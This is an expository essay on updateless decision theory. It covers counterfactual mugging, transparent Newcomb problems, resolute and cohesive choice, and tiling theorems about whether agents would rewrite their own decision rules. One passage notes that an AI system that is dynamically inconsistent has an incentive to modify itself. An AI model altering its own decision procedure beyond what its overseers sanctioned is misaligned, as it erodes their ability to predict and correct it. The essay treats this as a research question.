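# Updateless decision theory: when acting on the prior is justified, and when it is not

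## What does it mean to decide without updating?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal about how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. On the usual account, the agent revises its probabilities in light of the evidence, then picks the action that looks best by the revised probabilities. An updateless agent instead picks a whole plan of action using the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence, then carries out whichever part of the plan applies. Wei Dai published the first version in 2009 on the discussion site LessWrong. Much of the later work has appeared there and on its offshoots, and academic philosophers have developed some closely related ideas.

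The two ways of choosing lead to the same behaviour in most decisions. They lead to different behaviour when something in the world reacts to what the agent would do, sometimes in circumstances that never arise. Alex Appel's *UDT1.01* gives the example of a bank that uses a brain scanner to lend only to people who would predictably repay. If there are no courts and no reputations to lose, a borrower who decides afresh after receiving the money would have no reason to repay, so the bank never makes the loan.

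### The two rules

The vocabulary comes from an example in Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent announces a probability that the next ball will be red. Its expected score is highest when the announced probability matches the true chance.

The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before receiving any evidence. In this case, the prior makes every order of drawing equally likely. The agent's observation is the run of colours so far, and its action is the number it announces. A policy is a function that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Here the policy is a table with the entries 1/2 before the first draw, 4/9 after one red, 5/9 after one white, and so on for every possible run of colours.

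Write w for a complete way things could go, U(w) for its utility (a number for how good the agent takes it to be) and P for the prior. Expected utility is the average of U(w), with each w weighted by its probability. The two rules are then:

- Updateful: after observing o, take the action a that maximises Σ P(w | o, a) · U(w).
- Updateless: find the policy π that maximises Σ P(w | π) · U(w). After observing o, take the action π(o).

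The sums run over every w, and the vertical bar means "given". In the updateful rule, the observation comes after the bar and changes the weights. In the updateless rule, observations are "for locating yourself", as Appel puts it, and the agent uses the observation only at the last step, to look up its entry in the table.

The name "updateless" is therefore slightly misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to what it sees. In the urn problem, the best policy includes "after one red, announce 4/9", which is what an agent that revised its probabilities would announce. Dai included the example to show that the theory reproduces ordinary Bayesian behaviour where appropriate.

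The agreement has a simple cause. Let V(o, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. In an ordinary problem the value of a policy splits into separate pieces:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · V(o, π(o)), summed over the observations o.

Each piece involves only one entry of the policy, so the agent can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation separately, which is the updateful rule. This split works only if the chance of each observation doesn't depend on the policy and what the agent gets after an observation depends only on what it does there. Every case in which the updateful and updateless rules disagree breaks at least one of these conditions.

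Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that an agent that chooses policies can always choose to act as if it had updated, whereas an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. They conclude that policy-choosers outperform updaters wherever the two differ. This is correct if we evaluate performance using the prior. The dispute is over whether we should still use the prior for this once the evidence is in.

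### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case violates the second condition. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in a LessWrong post titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor that can work out how the agent would act, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement after the toss, when Omega reports tails and asks for the money.

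Nesov rules out the easy solutions. Omega makes the offer only once, and the agent will never meet Omega again. A contract signed beforehand would settle the matter, but the agent did not know about the game until after the coin had landed.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

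An updateless agent compares the figures in the last column and pays. An updateful agent has learned that the coin landed tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero, compares −$100 with $0, and keeps its money. Both agents accept every number in the table and disagree only about whether the heads column should still affect the decision.

Each column is a branch, a way things could turn out, along with the accompanying observations. The payoff in the heads branch depends on what the agent would do in the tails branch, so the value of a policy cannot be split into separate parts for each branch. The predictor does not have to be infallible for paying to be the better policy. Before the toss, the expected cost of a policy of paying is 0.5 × $100 = $50. If adopting the policy raises the chance that Omega foresees payment by d, the expected gain is 0.5 × $10,000 × d, which exceeds the cost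 when d is greater than one percentage point.

The same structure can also arise without a supernatural being. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant present an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low, an updateful Alice shows the card, because Bob then says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a card she hides is High, and she loses $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at p = 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. She does better on average by hiding Low cards because Bob then can't tell when she has a High one.

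### Newcomb's problem, with the boxes closed and open

The rules above do not specify what it means to weigh an outcome "given" an action. Philosophers have two main answers, which they usually explain with Newcomb's problem, published by Robert Nozick in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

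Under evidential decision theory, an agent weighs each outcome of an action by its probability given that the agent takes that action, then picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because people who do that average $990,000 and people who take both boxes average $11,000.

Causal decision theory weighs each outcome by how likely the action is to cause it, holding fixed whatever the action cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes, since the predictor has already left and the extra $1,000 is there either way.

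In their usual forms, evidential and causal decision theory are both updateful, so their agents refuse to pay Omega once they know the coin landed tails. Both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent will agree to pay at any time before it learns how the coin landed, while a causal agent will agree only before Omega models it. After that the prediction is fixed, so the causal agent sees nothing to gain by promising, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed.

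Making both boxes transparent brings the two theories together and sets both against the updateless rule. In the version used from here on, the small box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. The agent looks at both boxes and then chooses. With an infallible predictor, the possible policies pay as follows:

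| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | What the agent finds | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Either choice | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | Empty | $0 |

An updateless agent picks a policy from the top row. An updateful agent that saw a full box would take both boxes, getting $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, whether it reasoned causally or evidentially, because it would already know the contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent does not see a full box. The case violates the first condition because the chance of observing a full box depends on the agent's policy.

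Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a case of this kind from Allan Gibbard and William Harper to show that an evidential agent would expect to do better by following a different rule from its own. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, does not regard the low winnings as a fault. He holds that taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking only one, and that the one-boxers who leave as millionaires chose irrationally.

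### Where the idea came from

Nesov asked whether giving up the $100 was an example of winning, but offered no general theory. A commenter later pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar case in 2007 and credited it to Joshua Von Korff. Dai published the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. The name "Updateless Decision Theory" came later and appears in Dai's post only in a note added at the end. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Dai and Nesov as co-inventors, while LessWrong credits Dai alone.

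Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S, or more realistically one of many candidate programs, each with a weight. For each possible Y, S works out how those programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never discards the programs that its input seems to rule out. Some of them neither call S with X nor depend on its answer in any other way, so they contribute the same amount to every option's expected utility. S can safely ignore these programs, and doing so reproduces ordinary updating. In the mugging, the branch with the prize stays in the calculation because it contains a predictor whose prediction depends on what S returns when asked to pay.

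The original post combines judging options by the prior with treating a decision as the output of an algorithm, so that a predictor's accurate model of the agent gives the same answer the agent does. An agent could adopt the first idea without the second, and the arguments for them differ.

Dai found a flaw within months and published a repair on 19 February 2010. The first version, now known as UDT 1.0, judges actions by the prior but still chooses an action separately for each observation. A simple game described on LessWrong shows the problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but the agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. Suppose the agent treats its choice on the other side as independent of its current one, and assigns probability q to that choice being $20. Choosing $20 is then worth 20q and choosing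 $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent settles for $10 whenever q is below one third.

UDT 1.1 removes the problem by choosing the whole policy at once, and "$20 on either side" is clearly the best policy. Dai recalls in a comment under *UDT1.01* that he had assumed choosing each output well would amount to choosing the whole strategy well. Appel compares the agent's selves in different situations to players on one team. Even when the players share the same goals, they can get stuck in an arrangement that no single player can improve by acting alone.

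In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) writes UDT 1.1 as a calculation that takes no input. The agent scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, remembers the best one, and never has to compute another expected utility. This is hopeless in practice. Two actions and ten possible observations give 1,024 policies, and in multi-step problems the number of possible observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. The formula defines what an updateless agent should choose, but not how a real agent could find it.

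Choosing policies would also achieve nothing if the agent chose after updating. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, "refuse" is the best policy as well as the best action. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states that to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on its observations. UDT 1.0 stopped conditioning on observations but still chose single decisions.

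### Resolute choice and cohesive decision theory

Philosophers had been working on related problems for longer. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. His aim was dynamic consistency, which an agent has when its later choices agree with the plan it earlier judged best. In the chapter *Connections*, he describes dynamic consistency as a problem for agents who evaluate prospects in ways that do not fit standard expected utility theory. Such an agent can like a plan at the outset and dislike it halfway through.

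A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it will later want to abandon its plan and takes this into account, sometimes by paying a third party to do what it can't trust itself to do. A resolute agent adopts the plan and follows it, so it doesn't need to pay anyone. The obvious objection, which McClennen takes up in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), is that nobody can do this, because people make resolutions but decide again when it is time to act.

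The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking cannot affect the payment. Someone who knows they will reason this way tomorrow can hardly form the intention tonight. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that an agent who did well to adopt the plan of drinking is rationally required to drink, a conclusion other philosophers find absurd.

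Resolute choice closely resembles UDT, but it depends on the agent having adopted a plan. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen later summarised his aim as wanting agents "to be guided by plans that they have deliberately adopted". The agent in Nesov's story had never heard of the game, so it has no plan to be resolute about. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy the prior favours, whether or not it ever chose that policy.

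Meacham's cohesive decision theory comes much closer. He was replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had described agents whom standard decision theory leads step by step into disaster. Satan offers Eve the pieces of an apple, infinitely many of them and each smaller than the last, and will have her expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. Arntzenius and his colleagues blamed Eve's inability to bind herself in advance and cleared the theory. Meacham answered that a rule exists which would save her without any binding: do what you would have bound yourself to do. In his formula, the agent scores each comprehensive strategy, a function from decision problems to acts, by

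CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities and iu for its initial utilities. It then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. This is very nearly the updateless rule in other notation. Meacham says expressly that it requires no willpower, no foresight and no earlier commitment, which is where he parts from McClennen. The formula can also take a causal or an evidential reading of "ic(w : CS)", so the question of whether to update is separate from the older quarrel between those two theories.

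Meacham noticed that it is unclear which probabilities "ic" refers to, a problem that every updateless theory shares. Using the first beliefs the agent ever held seems arbitrary. He leans towards the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence, but this assumes there is a fact about what those would be.

### Coins, digits and missing hypotheses

An agent can be updateless about some kinds of information and not about others. In Nesov's story, the agent learns the result of the coin toss by observing the world. Omega could instead use the trillionth digit of pi, asking for $100 if it is odd and paying the prize if it is even. An agent that has never computed the digit may reasonably give each parity a probability of one half, so the expected-value calculation beforehand is the same as for the coin. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is odd.

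Empirical updatelessness means not updating on observations of the world. An agent with only this trait pays in the coin game but refuses in the digit game, which is known as counterlogical mugging. Logical updatelessness means not updating on the results of computation either, and an agent with both traits pays in both games. Dai's post gave the algorithm a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply probabilities for mathematical claims, but listed how the subroutine works as an open problem.

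An agent that relies entirely on its prior needs that prior to cover whatever might happen. Demski and Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise.

Suppose a learner is equally confident in two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. If the coin does land heads two times in three, the problem is realizable, and the learner's confidence in the right hypothesis climbs towards certainty. But if the coin alternates forever, starting with heads, both hypotheses fit equally well after every even number of tosses, and the learner returns to equal confidence. After every odd number, it has seen one extra head, so it raises its probability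 of heads to 5/9 just before a tail. It never learns the pattern, however many tosses it sees. An updateless agent with the same two hypotheses, scored for accuracy in the same way, would announce the same probabilities, because nothing in this problem links one branch to another.

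## Why follow the plan that looked best before the evidence?

The basic argument for updatelessness starts from the fact that every agent does something after each observation, and so follows some policy, even if it has never thought about policies. Suppose we list every policy open to the agent, including randomised ones if it can toss its own coins, and score each by its expected utility under the prior. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest score. Every other way of deciding also produces a policy on the list, so none can have a higher expected utility under the prior.

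This holds by definition, which is probably why it persuades few people who didn't already agree. It assumes that only the policy matters, not how the agent arrived at it. A billionaire who gave money to everyone who revised their probabilities in the ordinary way would break that assumption. It also assumes that a score calculated before the evidence came in is still the right one to use afterwards. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, compare an updateless agent to a utilitarian whose population consists of its own possible selves. The self who sees tails gives up its money because the selves gain overall. But someone who has just seen the coin land tails may question whether they owe anything to a self who doesn't exist.

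### Where the two rules agree

The question does not arise in a large class of problems, the ordinary ones described earlier, where the value of a policy is a sum with a separate term, P(o) · V(o, π(o)), for each observation.

Take the policy with the highest value and look at its entry for one observation o. If some other action a were better after o, putting a in that entry would raise the value of the whole policy by

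P(o) · [V(o, a) − V(o, π(o))]

and leave every other term unchanged. Whenever P(o) is greater than zero, this is a real improvement, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was already the best. So at every observation with positive prior probability, an updateless agent takes an action that an updateful agent would also accept. The reverse is true as well, because a policy made up of updateful choices makes each term of the sum as large as it can be.

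Observations with a prior probability of zero are an exception. Changing the plan's entry for one of them doesn't change the sum, so the updateless rule permits any action there. The textbook updateful rule gives no guidance either, because conditioning on such an observation requires dividing by zero.

The two rules can therefore differ only under cross-branch dependence, where a payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as the prize does in counterfactual mugging. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes also fits this description if we weight each branch by its probability, because whether the "empty" branch contributes anything to the total depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

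Demski and colleagues state the condition more generally, and note that Wei Dai made a similar observation in 2009. They write an action's expected utility as a sum over branches of each branch's utility times its probability, both conditional on the action. If the action has a negligible effect on the utility of the other branches and on the probability of every branch, an updateless agent behaves as though it had updated.

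Their illustration is a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where the prior treats every bias as equally likely. Omega asks for $10 and the prize is $100, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. Suppose ten practice tosses all land on the side where Omega would ask for money. The chance that the real toss lands the same way is then 11/12. What the agent should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

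- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after seeing those ten tosses. Paying is then worthwhile only if the chance of being asked is below 10/11, so the best policy is to refuse.
- Omega may instead award the prize with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. For each unit of prior probability that a run of tosses carries, paying after that run costs at most $10 and adds $50 to the expected prize. The best policy is to pay, whatever the practice tosses showed.

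An updateless agent thus uses the evidence from the practice tosses if Omega does and disregards it if Omega does.

### Would the agent keep its own rule?

Before the toss, an updateful agent and an updateless one agree that paying is the better policy. But the updateful agent can foresee that it will refuse if the coin lands tails. It would therefore give up almost $4,950 for the chance to rewrite its decision rule so that it pays on tails, though a causal agent would do this only if Omega had not yet examined it. LessWrong counts both causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically inconsistent on these grounds, and adds that an AI system with this trait has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

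Demski and colleagues mention a less fanciful example. An agent wants to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Once the attack has happened, retaliating would only add to the agent's losses, so a causal or evidential agent would not do it. Anyone who knows how the agent decides will therefore disregard the threat. The agent would be safer if it could bind itself to retaliate.

Dai has suggested the term "self-endorsement" for what such an agent lacks. A self-endorsing agent would keep its decision rule even if it could adopt any other. Similarly, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, it is among the theories an agent may use.

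The argument from rewriting supports being updateless only about evidence that arrives after the rewrite. An agent that rewrites itself on Tuesday judges the options by Tuesday's probabilities, so if it saw a coin land tails on Monday, it has no reason to commit itself to paying Omega over that coin. To justify acting on the original prior, defenders of UDT usually add that a rule an agent would discard at the first opportunity was a bad rule to start with, and that the agent's designer should have built in the updateless one. This is plausible, but it moves the question from the agent to the designer, who will judge by the designer's own probabilities.

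### Proofs that an updateless agent would leave itself alone

An updateless agent seems bound to endorse itself, since it follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to. Proving this took surprisingly long, and in 2024 Demski said he knew of no theorem showing it for UDT. *Understanding Trust*, which he drafted that year and completed with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in March 2025, contains three such theorems in its main text.

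A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The name comes from a tile that repeats across a plane. Demski's research agenda, *Seeking Collaborators*, treats tiling as a severe test that eliminates many decision theories that otherwise look good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on what they can prove. Martin Löb's theorem is an obstacle for such agents. Roughly, it implies that a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent can't approve a successor merely because the successor relies on the same kind of proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities escape this obstacle, but he did not show that any of them tile.

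In the model that Demski and colleagues use, some actions rewrite the agent by forcing particular entries into its policy. Each of these actions has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its circuits. If we replace every rewriting action with its double and write the forced entries directly into the policy, we get what they call the effective policy. It produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting.

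They also need the world to be fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on the details of how it thinks. For example, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk somewhere else, but not for running on a particular type of processor. Without some such assumption, the environment could punish any agent that kept its decision rule.

For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, fairness is enough to show that rewriting itself is never strictly better. Under fairness, two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility, and every policy that involves rewriting shares its effective policy with one that doesn't. In the mugging, for example, "rewrite myself to pay, then pay" and "pay" are both worth $4,950. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation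 never has to trust a later self. They want a theorem in which the earlier self trusts the later self without being able to predict what it will do.

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, because it chooses its actions one at a time. But the coordination problem described earlier would give it good reason to rewrite itself. One can rule out this problem by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged singly. Demski and colleagues prove that under this assumption UDT 1.0 has no strict preference for rewriting itself, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

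Their third theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. Let o be the agent's current observation and o′ another observation at which it will have to act.

- A rewriting action changes one entry of the policy, which cannot be its own, and cannot force any further rewriting.
- Rewriting oneself to take a certain action at o′ has the same expected utility as performing the harmless double, given that the policy already contains that action at o′.
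- The agent is certain that at o′ it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that is.
- The agent is certain that the action which looks best at o′ on its own also belongs to the best pair of actions for o and o′.
- Suppose the agent knows only that its action at o′ will be "the one from the best pair". Its best action at o then has an expected utility at least as high as the value of that pair.

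In the proof, fairness implies that rewriting is worth the same as an ordinary action at o together with a particular action at o′. That is worth no more than the best such pair of actions. By the final assumption, the best pair is worth no more than the agent's best action at o, given that the agent will later take the pair's action at o′. The agent already expects to take that later action, so this condition changes nothing. Rewriting is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

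Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their final assumption is demanding. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must judge the value of its later choice as well as if it foresaw that choice, even though it need not foresee it. They present the results as mathematical sketches, and the limits on rewriting are severe. They have established that an updateless agent can coherently approve of itself, provided it is unrealistically good at predicting how well it will do.

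In his January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls his September 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems assumed a separate class of rewriting actions, whose effects are known and never fail. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical agent, which can damage itself by accident. According to Demski's working notes (abramdemski, 2025), the paper came from an idea that Scott Garrabrant took up after hearing him talk about the theorems, which was that letting instances of UDT communicate might improve them.

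The unsigned note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the best pair. It allows the agent to fall short of that assumption by some amount ε, and shows that the agent's preference for rewriting itself is then at most ε. If the agent faces the choice repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error shrinks to zero under further conditions, including that the agent's action at one observation carries no information about its action at the other. The note proposes dropping this condition either by accepting a policy that may not be the best overall or by having the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary actions. The proofs also rely on coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured would help.

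Neither paper removes the need for fairness, and critics have found a weakness in that condition. An evidential agent judges an action partly by what it indicates about the choices of others. Suppose a person can either program a machine to take some action a thousand years from now or let it decide for itself, and it would take the same action either way. The programmer's choice probably correlates with other people's choices, and the machine's with those of other machines, so the two routes may differ in expected utility. An agent could then prefer to rewrite its successor even though it expected no change in behaviour. Defenders answer that every tiling theorem needs assumptions, and that it is more useful to ask when a rule tiles than whether it does. That is a sensible way to do the mathematics, but it leaves open whether real agents meet the condition.

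### Consistent without paying

Sylvester Kollin has objected that updateful agents need not be dynamically inconsistent. A sophisticated chooser, which McClennen contrasted with a resolute one, would reason backwards from the tails branch. It foresees that it would refuse to pay there, so it rules out "pay when asked" as a plan it could carry out. It adopts the best remaining plan, which is to refuse. When Omega asks for the money, it refuses, so its choices are consistent with its plan.

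This would be a complete answer if dynamic consistency were all UDT offered. Martín Soto, who had made the original claim of instability, replied that he meant something stronger. He calls a decision theory dynamically stable if an agent following it has no need of commitments, because it always acts as it would if it could bind itself to a plan. Kollin thought this sounded question-begging. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should act as if it had bound itself, so a definition of stability that requires this is not neutral between them.

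Self-endorsement is a fairer test because it applies the agent's own rule to the choice between rules. As Dai pointed out, a sophisticated chooser seems to fail this test, since before the toss it would choose to turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin accepts that sophistication may undermine itself in this way, though he thinks this could depend on how one interprets sophistication.

Even so, failing the test shows only that the agent had a good reason to bind itself before the toss. If it didn't bind itself and the coin has landed tails, we need a further premise to conclude that it should pay. Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same gap, between a good reason to form an intention tonight and a good reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. The result of the test also depends on when the agent takes it. An updateful agent that has already seen tails will choose its own rule for this decision,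 because it wants to be a different kind of agent only while it doesn't know how the coin landed.

### The best act and the best policy

Daniel Herrmann, Cole Wyeth and William MacAskill have each held, in somewhat different terms, that the two sides are answering different questions, one about which act is best now and the other about which policy is best overall. On this view, refusing Omega is the best act, paying is part of the best policy, and neither fact counts against the other. An updateful theorist can therefore accept the whole optimality argument and still refuse to pay the $100. Wyeth would go further and make the study of actions and the study of policies separate fields.

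Elias Schmied's 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a similar way out. Schmied describes a debate at an impasse. MacAskill and other critics object that these theories require people to make sacrifices for versions of themselves they have no reason to think exist, and they consider this objection decisive. Defenders insist that the advice makes sense. If the defenders are really proposing a theory of commitment, they need not be contradicting academic decision theorists.

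Demski resists this settlement by distinguishing advice from design. An adviser tells an agent what it should do at a single moment, given its current beliefs and available actions. A designer writes a decision procedure, which gives an action for every such moment, and then sees how it performs in a decision problem. The problem may call the procedure several times for different situations, as Omega does, but it may not inspect the code. This is close to the fairness assumption in the theorems.

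The distinction matters because an adviser can accept a problem that no designer could set up. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is harmless in itself, so causal decision theory favours it, even though smokers get cancer more often. But if all agents like this one reason causally, they all smoke, so smoking isn't correlated with the lesion among them and the statistics in the story can't be true of them. The transparent boxes problem, by contrast, could be run on any procedure, even though some agents will never see certain combinations of boxes. A designer would check what the procedure does on seeing a full box, fill the large box or leave it empty accordingly, and then let the procedure choose. An adviser sees only beliefs and options at a single moment, so the two problems look equally sound to an adviser.

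Demski concludes that we should judge decision procedures by how they perform on average in problems that can be set up for them, when the agent's beliefs match how the problem actually runs. By that measure, agents that leave the small box and agents that pay Omega do better. David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, wanted a theory that could tell even a somewhat irrational agent with poor self-knowledge what to do. Demski replies that nobody designs flaws into an agent on purpose.

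MacAskill could accept nearly all of this as an excellent answer to the question about policies, so Demski offers a second argument, aimed at the adviser. He says an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's teeth and heart both keep it alive. Good advice to one part should not set it against the others. If the self who sees tails refuses to pay, it saves $100 but costs the self who sees heads $10,000, which looks like one part of the agent working against another.

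This argument has some force, but only if the two selves want the same thing, and Demski allows that they may not. An agent might care about how things go in the actual world and not in the one where the coin fell the other way. Its uncertainty about the coin would then be part of its uncertainty about what to care about, and it could refuse Omega without working against itself. Demski says he has not fully worked out this picture. If it is right, the appeal to shared purpose cannot show that every rational agent should pay, because some agents do not care what happens in the other branch.

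### Trusting the prior

Demski also concedes that the designer's approach has a drawback. A causal or evidential agent can choose using only its present beliefs and, if it is causal, its view of what causes what. An updateless agent also needs a prior, and a decision problem doesn't come with one. UDT therefore identifies the best procedure for each problem once someone has supplied the probabilities, but it doesn't identify a single procedure that is best for all problems. Two updateless agents with different priors could both satisfy every condition in the theorems, yet one could pay when Omega asks for money while the other refuses.

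All the arguments for keeping to the plan depend on the prior probabilities. The optimality argument ranks policies by them, the updateful agent uses them to decide to rewrite itself before the toss, and the theorems concern what an agent prefers according to them. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes UDT as working well in well-defined problems with high prior probability, but as failing in some senses to learn.

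Suppose an updateless agent starts out certain that Omega's coin is fair, but it actually lands tails 999 times in 1,000. The agent pays whenever it is asked. It wins $10,000 once in 1,000 games and gives up $100 in each of the rest, for an average loss of about $90 a game. An updateful agent with the same false belief refuses each time and loses nothing.

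## When does a prior mean more than an opinion?

An agent that is certain Omega's coin is fair loses money if the coin is heavily biased, because its prior is wrong. The prior represents a frequency, the share of Omega's tosses that land heads, so anyone who can watch enough tosses can check it. A prior about something that happens only once, or that nobody can sample, is much harder to distinguish from an opinion. The case for empirical updatelessness is strongest in situations that recur, where the prior records how often each one occurs.

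### A fresh coin every round

Suppose Omega comes back every day with a new toss of a fair coin. Each day Omega works out afresh what the agent would do if asked, so the agent can't build a reputation by paying. An agent that pays whenever asked receives $10,000 on about half the days and gives up $100 on the rest. By the law of large numbers, its average gain over many independent rounds approaches the expected value of a single round, $4,950, while an agent that refuses gets nothing. During the first hundred days, a single head more than covers all the payments, so after ten days the paying agent is behind only if every toss has landed tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

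In a repeated game, the complaint about the self who doesn't exist no longer applies, because the coin lands heads on other days and the same agent gets the prize. A causal agent still refuses to pay, because today's coin has already landed and paying today has no effect on Omega's later predictions, so it ends up with nothing. An evidential agent might pay if it took paying today as a sign that it would pay in future. If Omega instead based its predictions on the agent's record, a causal agent would pay too, as an ordinary investment in its reputation.

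The coins have to be independent. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a game in which Omega returns a week later and asks again based on the same toss. A thousand rounds of that game would contain only one sample of the coin.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. Let q be the chance that it lands on the side with the prize. Paying then earns, on average,

10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100 dollars a round,

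which is positive when q is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. An agent can therefore hold a quite inaccurate prior and still choose correctly. If it believes q is 0.5 and the truth is 0.3, it pays, and it is right to pay. If the truth is 0.005, it loses $49.50 a round.

Sampling would reveal this mistake quickly. The chance of seeing no heads in twenty tosses is less than one in a million if q is 0.5, and about 90% if q is 0.005. Establishing that q is below the threshold of 1/101 takes longer. If q is 0.005, it takes roughly 800 tosses for the standard error of the observed frequency to shrink to half the gap between q and the threshold. Whoever sets the agent's prior can collect this evidence before setting it.

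A prior can also be useful without matching any frequency, provided it gives the truth a reasonable weight. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines an agent's regret in an environment as how much worse it does there than the best policy for that environment, and its Bayesian regret as its average regret under the prior. Because regret is never negative, an agent with Bayesian regret B has regret of at most B/w in the true environment, where w is that environment's prior probability. If B is $10, the limit is $20 when w is one half and $10 million when w is one in a million. When w is zero, the Bayesian regret sets no limit on regret in the true environment.

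### Scoring actions and scoring policies

So far the agent has known the rules of the game. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies decision theory as a branch of learning theory, considers causal and evidential decision theory toy models because they assume an agent that already knows how the world works. A learner has to discover from its payoffs whether to pay Omega, and what it learns depends on which payoffs it tracks.

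Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that researchers analysing it usually assume the environment reacts to the agent's actions and not to its policy. A common type of agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each action in each situation, and over time it chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

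In the repeated mugging, this learner makes a choice only when it has lost the toss and Omega asks it to pay. Paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it soon learns to refuse. The prizes arrive when the coin lands heads and the learner has made no choice, so they never raise its estimate of the value of paying. Suppose it starts by paying half the time, and Omega awards the prize with a probability equal to the learner's current chance of paying. Its average income starts at $2,475 a round and falls towards zero as its estimates get more accurate.

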